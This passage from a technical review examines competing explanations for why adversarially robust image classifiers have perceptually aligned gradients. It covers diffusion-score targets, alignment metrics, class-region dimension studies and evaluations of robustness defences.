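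Visual similarity is also a weak test of whether a gradient has the right sign. People can recognise the subject of a photographic negative, so a gradient and its opposite may look alike, even though following them would change an image in opposite ways. LPIPS is therefore better suited to testing whether gradients highlight the right features than whether they can be used to generate images.

Small adversarial perturbations can make LPIPS disagree badly with human judgements, so it may also be unreliable on inputs as unusual as gradients. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) offers an alternative based on robust versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. But a metric built on a robust network's features might favour the gradients of robust networks for that reason alone.

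LPIPS also has no obvious chance level here. Comparing each gradient with the score of a different photograph would provide one and show how much of the resemblance is specific to the image.

### The difference between two scores

Srinivas and colleagues list the use of the score as a limitation, because they had no better stand-in for the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier. Ganz and colleagues had already constructed one for a different purpose. Their target gradient for class $y$ is

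$$g_y(x)=\nabla\log p_\sigma(x\mid y)-\nabla\log p_\sigma(x),$$

the class-conditional score minus the unconditional one, which is the log-probability gradient of an ideal classifier at noise level $\sigma$. The subtraction removes most of the photograph's own detail.

They trained a single diffusion model with an extra label for "no class given", so both scores came from the same network and needed no rescaling. For every training image they computed one target per class, which makes half a million targets for CIFAR-10. A classifier then learned to minimise

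$$L+\lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla f_c(x),\,g_c(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Training used only clean images and did not penalise the gradients' length. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 kept 55.39% accuracy under AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 60.82% for an adversarially trained one.

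The loss compares the gradients of the logits with targets that are gradients of log-probabilities. If the logit gradients matched their targets in both length and direction, their probability-weighted sum would be zero, and the implicit density would be flat at the training images. Training does not force this, because the cosine does not depend on length. Still, a classifier could minimize the loss perfectly without learning which images are common.

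The noise level matters because the classifier works on clean images, while the formula describes noisy ones. Ganz and colleagues assume that $\log p(y\mid x)$ is about the same for clean and noisy images at a suitable noise level. They chose a medium level because they report that too much noise gives targets unrelated to the image, while too little gives targets without visible meaning.

The denoiser formula explains the failure with strong noise. When noise overwhelms the image, the best guess at a clean image of class $y$ is the average of that class, whatever the input. The target then becomes the difference between the class average and the average of all images, divided by $\sigma^2$, which is the same for every photograph.

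For weak noise, Ganz and colleagues' reason is that the conditional and unconditional scores are almost identical. In the earlier example with clean pixel values of $1$ and $-1$, this is true for the image's own class. At a clean value of 1, the target for that class is 0.10 when $\sigma=3$, 0.24 when $\sigma=1$ and only 0.003 when $\sigma=0.5$. But the ideal target for the other class at $\sigma=0.5$ is about $-8$, because the ideal denoiser for that class always returns $-1$. A real diffusion model probably behaves differently. Its training data contain no cats labelled "ship", and it can remove faint noise without using the label, so it may return nearly the same cat for either label.

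*Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) suggests a way to choose the noise level without relying on appearance. It defines the mean squared difference between conditional and unconditional scores at each level, which equals the mean squared length of the ideal log-probability gradient. This quantity controls how much worse denoising is when the denoiser is not given the label. In the one-pixel example, it is close to zero for very weak and very strong noise and larger in between.

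Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by looking at how large targeted attacks changed test images. They noted that no quantitative measure of alignment existed, and that countless directions can make an image look more like a given class. A classifier's gradient can therefore be meaningful and still differ from any one of those directions. Even so, comparing the log-probability gradients of Srinivas and colleagues' networks with these score differences would test the theory about ideal classifiers more directly than the original experiment did.

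### Cosine similarity, frequency content and human judgements

Cosine similarity avoids LPIPS's dependence on colour scaling and takes signs into account. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) discusses using it to compare the loss gradients of two classifiers, and criticises it for treating every pixel as active when the values of robust gradients are concentrated near zero. If a sparse gradient matched the score exactly on pixels containing 20% of the score's squared length and was zero elsewhere, their cosine similarity would be only 0.45. Cosine similarity is also sensitive to position. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel stripes sideways by one pixel can change the value from 1 to $-1$, though people would see almost the same pattern.

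Frequency content is a simpler measure and doesn't require estimating a score. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) uses the Fourier transform to split each input gradient into coarse and fine waves, then calculates the share of the log-magnitude spectrum in the upper half of the frequency range. This share averaged about 0.48 for ordinary networks and 0.28 for robust ones. White noise would give 0.5, so ordinary gradients are close to white noise by this measure.

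This measure gives the same value to a picture and to blurred noise with the same spectrum. Smoothness is also not unique to robust networks, since an ordinary vision transformer scored 0.37, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary ResNet-50. The measure also depends on the gradient's size because it uses $\log(1+|G|)$ for a wave of magnitude $|G|$. If two waves have magnitudes 10 and 1, the weaker one's share is 0.22, but dividing both magnitudes by 100 lowers that share to 0.09. Robust gradients are usually smaller, so their size could explain part of the gap unless the calculation first rescales all gradients to the same size.

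*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) links high-frequency detail in a gradient to sharp changes in the network's function, for data such as images, whose neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The amount of such detail would then reflect the network's smoothness more than what it has learned about images.

Two other measures also don't require an estimated score. Lunk and colleagues compare networks by the average $\ell_1$ norm of their gradients. Adversarial training reduces this norm, but dividing all the logits by 10 would also reduce the norm of the logit gradients. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* measures how much a classifier's gradient changes over the steps of a diffusion process on photographs of celebrities. The robust classifier's gradients were far more stable than the non-robust one's, but a gradient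 that showed the same meaningless pattern at every step would be even more stable.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that, among published CIFAR-10 classifiers, the more robust ones have internal representations closer to those of a diffusion model. The paper points out that their higher accuracy on clean images could explain this. Many of them were also trained on synthetic images, which could make their representations similar to a generator's regardless of robustness. Similar representations also do not guarantee similar input gradients.

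Human judgements are the most direct test of whether a gradient is perceptually aligned, but most recent studies with people examine other properties. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares many vision models and concludes that different forms of alignment with human perception relate to robustness in different ways. Reznik and colleagues tested only classifiers' decisions, which agreed poorly with people's. Their method for generating images uses a classifier's outputs but not its gradients, so this result does not show whether the gradients at ordinary photographs look meaningful. They also describe earlier work that used gradients to alter pixels until two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. People often could not recognise anything in the resulting images.

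## Predictions on which the explanations disagree

Several of the explanations predict nearly the same gradients for ordinary photographs, so researchers need unusual inputs, training or data to tell them apart. The table lists what each explanation predicts, with a dash where it makes no definite prediction. "Ideal classifier" covers both the comparison with the Bayes-optimal classifier and the difference-of-denoisers formula.

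| Test | Off-manifold robustness | Logits as energies | Ideal classifier | Large margin | Small gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input moved off the manifold | Gradient stays tangent | Logit gradient points back to the data and grows | Tangent if the classes share a surface | – | – |
| Extent of class regions | Far along normal directions | High logits only near the data | High probabilities far along normal directions, if the classes share a surface | At least as wide as the margin | – |
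| Ever stronger robust training | Normal part shrinks first, tangent part later | – | Alignment peaks | Alignment rises with the margin | Gradients keep shrinking |
| $\ell_\infty$ instead of $\ell_2$ limit | Less tangent gradients | – | No change | – | Sparser gradients |
| Data that fill the whole space | No effect | Effect possible | Effect possible | Effect | Effect |
| Same function added to all logits | Logit gradients can leave the manifold | Logit gradients stop matching the score | No change | Margins unchanged | Loss gradients unchanged |
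| Aligned gradients with little robustness | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Expected |

### Explanations that overlap

Some of these disagreements are only apparent. If the data lie on a surface and the penalty measures the gradient's Euclidean length, favoring small gradients first removes the component normal to the surface. The off-manifold explanation is then a special case of the small-gradient one, and training with weak Gaussian noise is another way to impose the same penalty. Walker and colleagues' result that the gradient is proportional to the image follows from the same reasoning when a network can fit each training image separately.

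The ideal-classifier and small-gradient explanations can also both apply. If the data lie on the $x_1$ axis, accuracy determines the coefficient of $x_1$ and the penalty sets the coefficient of $x_2$ to zero. The explanations conflict when a direction in which the data vary little carries information about the label. In the earlier Gaussian example, with class means at $\pm(1,0.3)$ and variances of 1 and 0.01, the ideal gradient is proportional to $(1,30)$. Robust training turns the gradient towards $(1,0.3)$ and so moves the classifier away from the ideal one.

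The energy-based and off-manifold explanations, as noted earlier, conflict only if both describe the same output.

### Gradients off the manifold

Suppose the manifold is flat and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. At a distance $r$ from the manifold, the normal part of the class-conditional score has length $r/\sigma^2$, whereas the gradient of a function that depends only on the nearest manifold point has no normal part. A ReLU network can approximate the score only over a limited range, because it has finitely many linear pieces, so its gradient eventually stops changing along any straight line.

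Some evidence from ordinary networks counts against both predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret found that noise raised their ordinary network's implicit density on average, whereas a logit equal to the true log density would fall by $r^2/2\sigma^2$ as an image moved a distance $r$ off the manifold.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that adversarial examples tend to leave the manifold, often nearly perpendicular to it. It argues that a well-trained network has almost the same loss everywhere on the manifold, so the loss gradient must be approximately normal to the manifold. This follows if the loss is exactly constant, but a nearly constant loss is not enough. For example, if $f=3x_1$ and the data lie on the $x_1$ axis, the loss is almost flat far from the decision boundary, but its gradient is exactly tangent to the manifold.

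*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) measures the angle directly on artificial data with two classes on concentric circles. In the plane, 88% of one-step attacks pointed within 10 degrees of the normal direction, compared with 11% expected for random directions, but a classifier has to respond to radial changes to separate concentric circles. In versions with up to 500 normal directions, nearly all the attacks were within 20 degrees of the normal space. With 500 normal directions, this is weak evidence because a random vector would typically be within 3 degrees.

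Srinivas and colleagues repeated their sensitivity test on robust networks with perturbations of several lengths. The test measures how much the outputs change, but not the gradient's direction at the perturbed image.

The generated digits of Bordt and colleagues would allow a direct test, because their manifold is known. One would move each digit by set distances in random directions normal to the manifold, then split the logit and log-probability gradients at each new point into tangent and normal parts. If the normal part of the logit gradient grew with distance and pointed back to the digit, that would support the energy-based explanation; if it stayed small, that would support the off-manifold one. The log-probability gradient is a useful control, since it should stay mostly tangent under both explanations if different digits share a surface.

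### How far class regions extend

If a classifier is robust off the data manifold, an image keeps its classification as it moves in a direction normal to the manifold, so the region belonging to a class should extend far from the data. If logits are log densities, high logits should occur only close to the data. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured regions of confident classification in 18 CIFAR-10 networks.

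They define a class's region as all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and step along the log-probability gradient, clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1. They stop once the probability exceeds 0.9, and repeat this for up to a million starting images.

They estimate the dimension of the resulting samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal components:

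$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If the variance is the same in every direction, this equals the number of directions. Variances of 1, 1 and 0.1 give 2.2. The other estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest one. In $d$ dimensions, this ratio exceeds $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$, so the two distances are almost equal when $d$ is large. This estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, so the values for networks are lower bounds.

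| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so by the first measure the ordinary network's samples fill nearly the whole space. More robust networks generally had lower values. The same trend appeared on ImageNet with a threshold of 0.8, where an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

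The region was also farther from random noise in more robust networks. For the lowest-dimensional regions, gradient ascent moved the starting image by a squared distance of about 600, while the average squared distance between two random noise images is 512. In ordinary networks, gradient ascent moved the image by a distance close to zero. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples exist because class regions fill so much of image space that every image is close to every class's region.

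The shrinking regions are weaker evidence for the energy-based explanation than they seem, because a class probability is a ratio of densities and can be high where every class has low density. Suppose the classes are at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The ideal classifier gives the first class a probability above 0.9 wherever $x_1>1.1$, however large $x_2$ is. Moving from $x_2=0$ to $x_2=5$ reduces the density by a factor of more than 200,000 but doesn't change the probability. Under both explanations, regions of high class probability should therefore extend far along shared normal directions. To distinguish the explanations, the sampling would have to use a threshold on the logit.

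The participation ratio also depends heavily on the starting noise. A million images of unaltered noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the value for the ordinary network. The gradient steps for that network were so short that the samples were still essentially the noise they started from. This shows that the network's class regions pass close to nearly every noise image, but it is weak evidence about their shape.

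For robust networks, the participation ratio can be low even when all the original noise remains. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12 in every direction, and adding a variance of 6.1 in ten directions lowers the ratio from 3,072 to about 250. The off-manifold explanation would predict a similar result, because a tangent gradient adds structure along the manifold and leaves the noise normal to the manifold unchanged.

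The full set of variances is more informative. For real images, many are below one millionth. For ordinary networks, they cluster around 0.1, as expected for noise. For robust networks, they are more spread out, but Salvatore and colleagues found no long tail of tiny values like that of real images. If the gradients had pointed back to the data at every step, they should have removed most of the variation in normal directions. The missing tail is some evidence that the logit gradient does not act as a true score, although the steps followed the gradient of the log-probability, in which the normal components shared by the class scores would cancel.

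The fixed threshold is another problem. Robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, so most real photographs fall outside the regions in the study. With two classes, multiplying the logits by 3.55 would raise a probability from 65% to 90%, which would enlarge the region without changing any prediction or the network's robustness. A threshold set from each network's confidence on real images would be fairer.

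Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, replacing the threshold on class probability with one on the similarity CLIP computes between an image and a text. They required a similarity of 0.6, about twice what real photographs usually reach. For images of CIFAR-10 size, the participation ratio was still about 2,650. For full-size images, a string of random letters gave about the same dimension as a real description. So a high absolute score does not keep images close to the data either, at least in a model without robust training.

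Some class regions of the most robust networks produced recognisable pictures. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the recognisable pictures were a horse, a dog and a deer, from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced only noise-like pictures, with ratios from 1,397 to 3,016. So even an adversarially trained network's gradients can fail to form an object when the starting point is far from any photograph.

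In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) found the opposite trend for a different kind of robustness. They took random flat slices of image space through a training image from another class and searched each slice for an image that the classifier assigned to the target class with a probability of at least 50%. If slices of dimension $d$ are just large enough to contain such an image, the estimated dimension of the target class's region is 3,072 minus $d$. For an ordinary ResNet, the estimate was above 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class.

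Networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to Gaussian noise and to common image corruptions. This fits the off-manifold explanation. Random noise is mostly normal to the data, so a network unaffected by such noise should have class regions that extend far in those directions. But Fort and colleagues also found larger regions in wider networks and in networks trained on more data, so better training in general could explain the correlation. Averaging the predictions of several networks improved performance but made the regions smaller.

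A clearer test would start from real images instead of noise. It would move each image off the data manifold in known normal directions and record the distance at which the predicted class changes and the distance at which the original class's logit falls below the values typical of real images. If the logit fell well before the class changed, the network would have both a density-like logit and a classification that is robust off the manifold.

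### A peak or a steady rise

If gradients look like images because the classifier resembles the ideal one, alignment should peak at some level of robustness and then decline. Under a simple margin account, the gradient should increasingly resemble the image as the margin grows. Srinivas and colleagues found that alignment peaked, while Etmann and colleagues found that it rose on ImageNet, and rose and then leveled off on MNIST.

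These results do not contradict each other. Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients with an estimated score and plotted alignment against the strength of training, whereas Etmann and colleagues compared gradients with the image itself and plotted alignment against the robustness their networks achieved. Very strong regularization can make a network nearly constant, so that it misclassifies many images and has no useful margin around them. The margin account would then also predict that alignment declines as training gets stronger.

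Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, found peaks in two practical uses of robust networks. They used heatmaps from ResNet-50s to draw boxes around birds, and counted a box as correct if it overlapped enough with the true one. They also trained networks on photographed house numbers and tested them on handwritten digits. The two tasks use different units for the training limits $\varepsilon$ in the table.

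| Training | Birds located | Training | Handwritten digits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.37% | Ordinary | 53.98% |
| $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 77.93% | $\varepsilon=1/255$ | 75.99% |
| $\varepsilon=1$ | 74.55% | $\varepsilon=2/255$ | 75.73% |
| – | – | $\varepsilon=4/255$ | 77.26% |
| $\varepsilon=2$ | 69.93% | $\varepsilon=8/255$ | 69.25% |

Moderate robustness was most useful in both tasks. However, heatmaps of this kind come from a network's last layers, not its input gradient, so this result is only indirect evidence for a peak in gradient alignment. Training with weak Gaussian noise improved digit recognition almost as much, to 74.65%.

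Varying the amount of data is another way to separate the two explanations. Walker and colleagues found that alignment between gradient and image fell as they increased data augmentation. They also show how to build a network that is perfectly aligned at every training image, but its weights must grow with the dataset. More data should, however, make a network resemble the ideal classifier more closely, since it helps the network learn the true class probabilities. An experiment could keep the training method fixed, vary the number of images, and compare each log-probability gradient with both the image and the difference between two estimated scores. Plotting both results against measured margins would also show whether one peaks while the other keeps rising.

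### Changing the perturbation norm

The small-gradient explanation predicts sparser gradients after $\ell_\infty$ training but not after $\ell_2$ training, and Lunk and colleagues found this difference on CIFAR-10. The other explanations do not predict it so directly. An ideal classifier depends only on the data, so its gradient cannot depend on the norm used in training. With cross-entropy, the sparsity theorem also gives the same limit for both norms, so the observed difference must come from perturbations of finite size or from imperfect training.

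A stronger test would change the basis in which the penalty favors sparse gradients. Any image is a sum of cosine waves, so the attacker could be allowed to change the coefficient of each wave, instead of each pixel, by up to $\varepsilon$. If an orthogonal matrix $F$ converts pixels into these coefficients, the first-order penalty becomes $\varepsilon\|F\nabla_xL\|_1$. For a classifier trained against this attacker on the same photographs and labels, the small-gradient explanation predicts gradients made of a few waves that spread across the whole picture. If the gradients still traced the edges of the object, the data would influence them more than the norm does.

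### Data that fill the whole space

If the data fill the whole space, every direction is tangent and every gradient has a normal share of zero. The off-manifold explanation, taken literally, then predicts that robust training has no effect. Lunk and colleagues' theorem requires such data. Kim and colleagues' Gaussian clouds in the plane also have no normal directions, yet adversarial training changed the gradient's direction there, so the effect does not require a lower-dimensional surface.

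A weaker form of the off-manifold explanation could still hold, with directions of low variance replacing directions normal to the manifold. One could test this version by making the variance equal in all directions. Take two Gaussian classes with means $\pm(1,0.3)$ and variance 1 in both directions. The linear classifier that is most accurate under an $\ell_2$ attack has a gradient along $(1,0.3)$, as does the ideal classifier without an attack. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$, each entry of the most accurate linear classifier's gradient shrinks by $\varepsilon$ until it reaches zero. This gradient points along $(0.9,0.2)$ for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and along $(1,0)$ for $\varepsilon=0.35$.

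Artificial images with adjustable variances would extend this test to deep networks. If low-variance directions cause the turn produced by $\ell_2$ training, it should disappear as the variances become equal. The sparsity caused by $\ell_\infty$ training should remain. If $\ell_2$ training still made a deep network's gradients much cleaner with equal variances, it would probably be suppressing errors from fitting a limited number of images.

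### Adding one function to every logit

For a network that has already been trained, the result of this test is certain, because adding the same function to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Adding $h^\top x$ to every logit, where $h$ is any picture, adds $h$ to every logit gradient, so one could make the logit gradients of even the most robust classifier show an unrelated picture.

The open question is how much of the structure in real logit gradients comes from a function that all the logits share. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that score matching and adversarial training may have similar effects, because both often involve penalties on the gradient. But the adversarial loss does not depend on the shared function, which score matching acts on directly.

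Their score-matched and anti-score-matched networks could help to settle this. They reported differences in the logit gradients, so the next step would be to compare the same networks' log-probability gradients. If anti-score-matching made only the logit gradients noisier, it changed mainly the shared function. If it made the log-probability gradients noisier too, it also damaged what the network learned about the classes.

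### Aligned gradients with little robustness

Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of different sizes, then measured their accuracy under projected gradient descent with ten steps.

| Training limit | No attack | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
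| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Even with a limit of 1/255, the gradients visibly resembled the image. Changes of up to 32/255 per pixel often made a picture look like another class, as with more robust networks. Aggarwal and colleagues judged this by eye, and the network did have some robustness, withstanding about a third of the attacks of size 4/255. Still, its gradients improved without a loss of accuracy. Lunk and colleagues similarly found that training against small attacks shortened the gradients considerably while keeping accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

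These results fit the trade-off argument well, because under that argument even a weak penalty can eventually remove the normal part of the gradient. A tangent gradient also does not guarantee a large margin. If two images of different classes lie 0.02 apart along the manifold, the boundary is within 0.01 of at least one of them, even if the gradient is perfectly tangent.

The margin explanation accounts less well for these results. A Euclidean margin of 0.22 is enough for a linear classifier to withstand every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 1/255. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, so a cosine of 0.008 between image and gradient gives this margin. A random direction typically has a cosine of 0.018, so a classifier can have this margin without its gradient resembling the image.

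A later defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, also had aligned gradients but was even less robust relative to its claims. It feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers. Large attacks on it that start from a blank image create features of the chosen class. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that it kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255.

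They then designed attacks specifically for this defence. They averaged the predictions instead of using the defence's own rule for combining them, computed perturbations for that version, and averaged the gradients over many random draws. Applied to the original defence, the best combination of attacks reduced accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%. These figures come from only 100 test images per dataset, but the drop is far too large to be sampling error. Zhang and colleagues still describe the gradients as highly perceptually aligned, and name an older defence, ME-Net, that also has interpretable gradients and low robustness.

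The design of the defence may explain much of the alignment. A gradient that passes through an 8 by 8 copy of the image cannot contain much finer detail than that copy, and averaging over noise, as in SmoothGrad, removes more of the detail. Input processing can therefore make gradients smoother without making the classifier robust to worst-case perturbations.

Training classifiers to have meaningful-looking gradients has had mixed results as a defence. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained substantial robustness on ImageNet by aligning gradients with image edges. They note that earlier work, which aligned gradients with representative pictures of each class, helped only slightly on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

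Even robustness to tangent and normal perturbations separately does not guarantee robustness in general. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, prove that the overall adversarial risk can be positive when the risks from purely normal and purely tangent perturbations are both zero. Suppose the data are spread along the $x_1$ axis and a classifier is wrong only at the point $(0,0.1)$. A normal perturbation can reach this point only from $(0,0)$, where a data point lies with probability zero. But an attacker who can move points by up to 0.2 can reach it diagonally from every data point within 0.17 of the origin.
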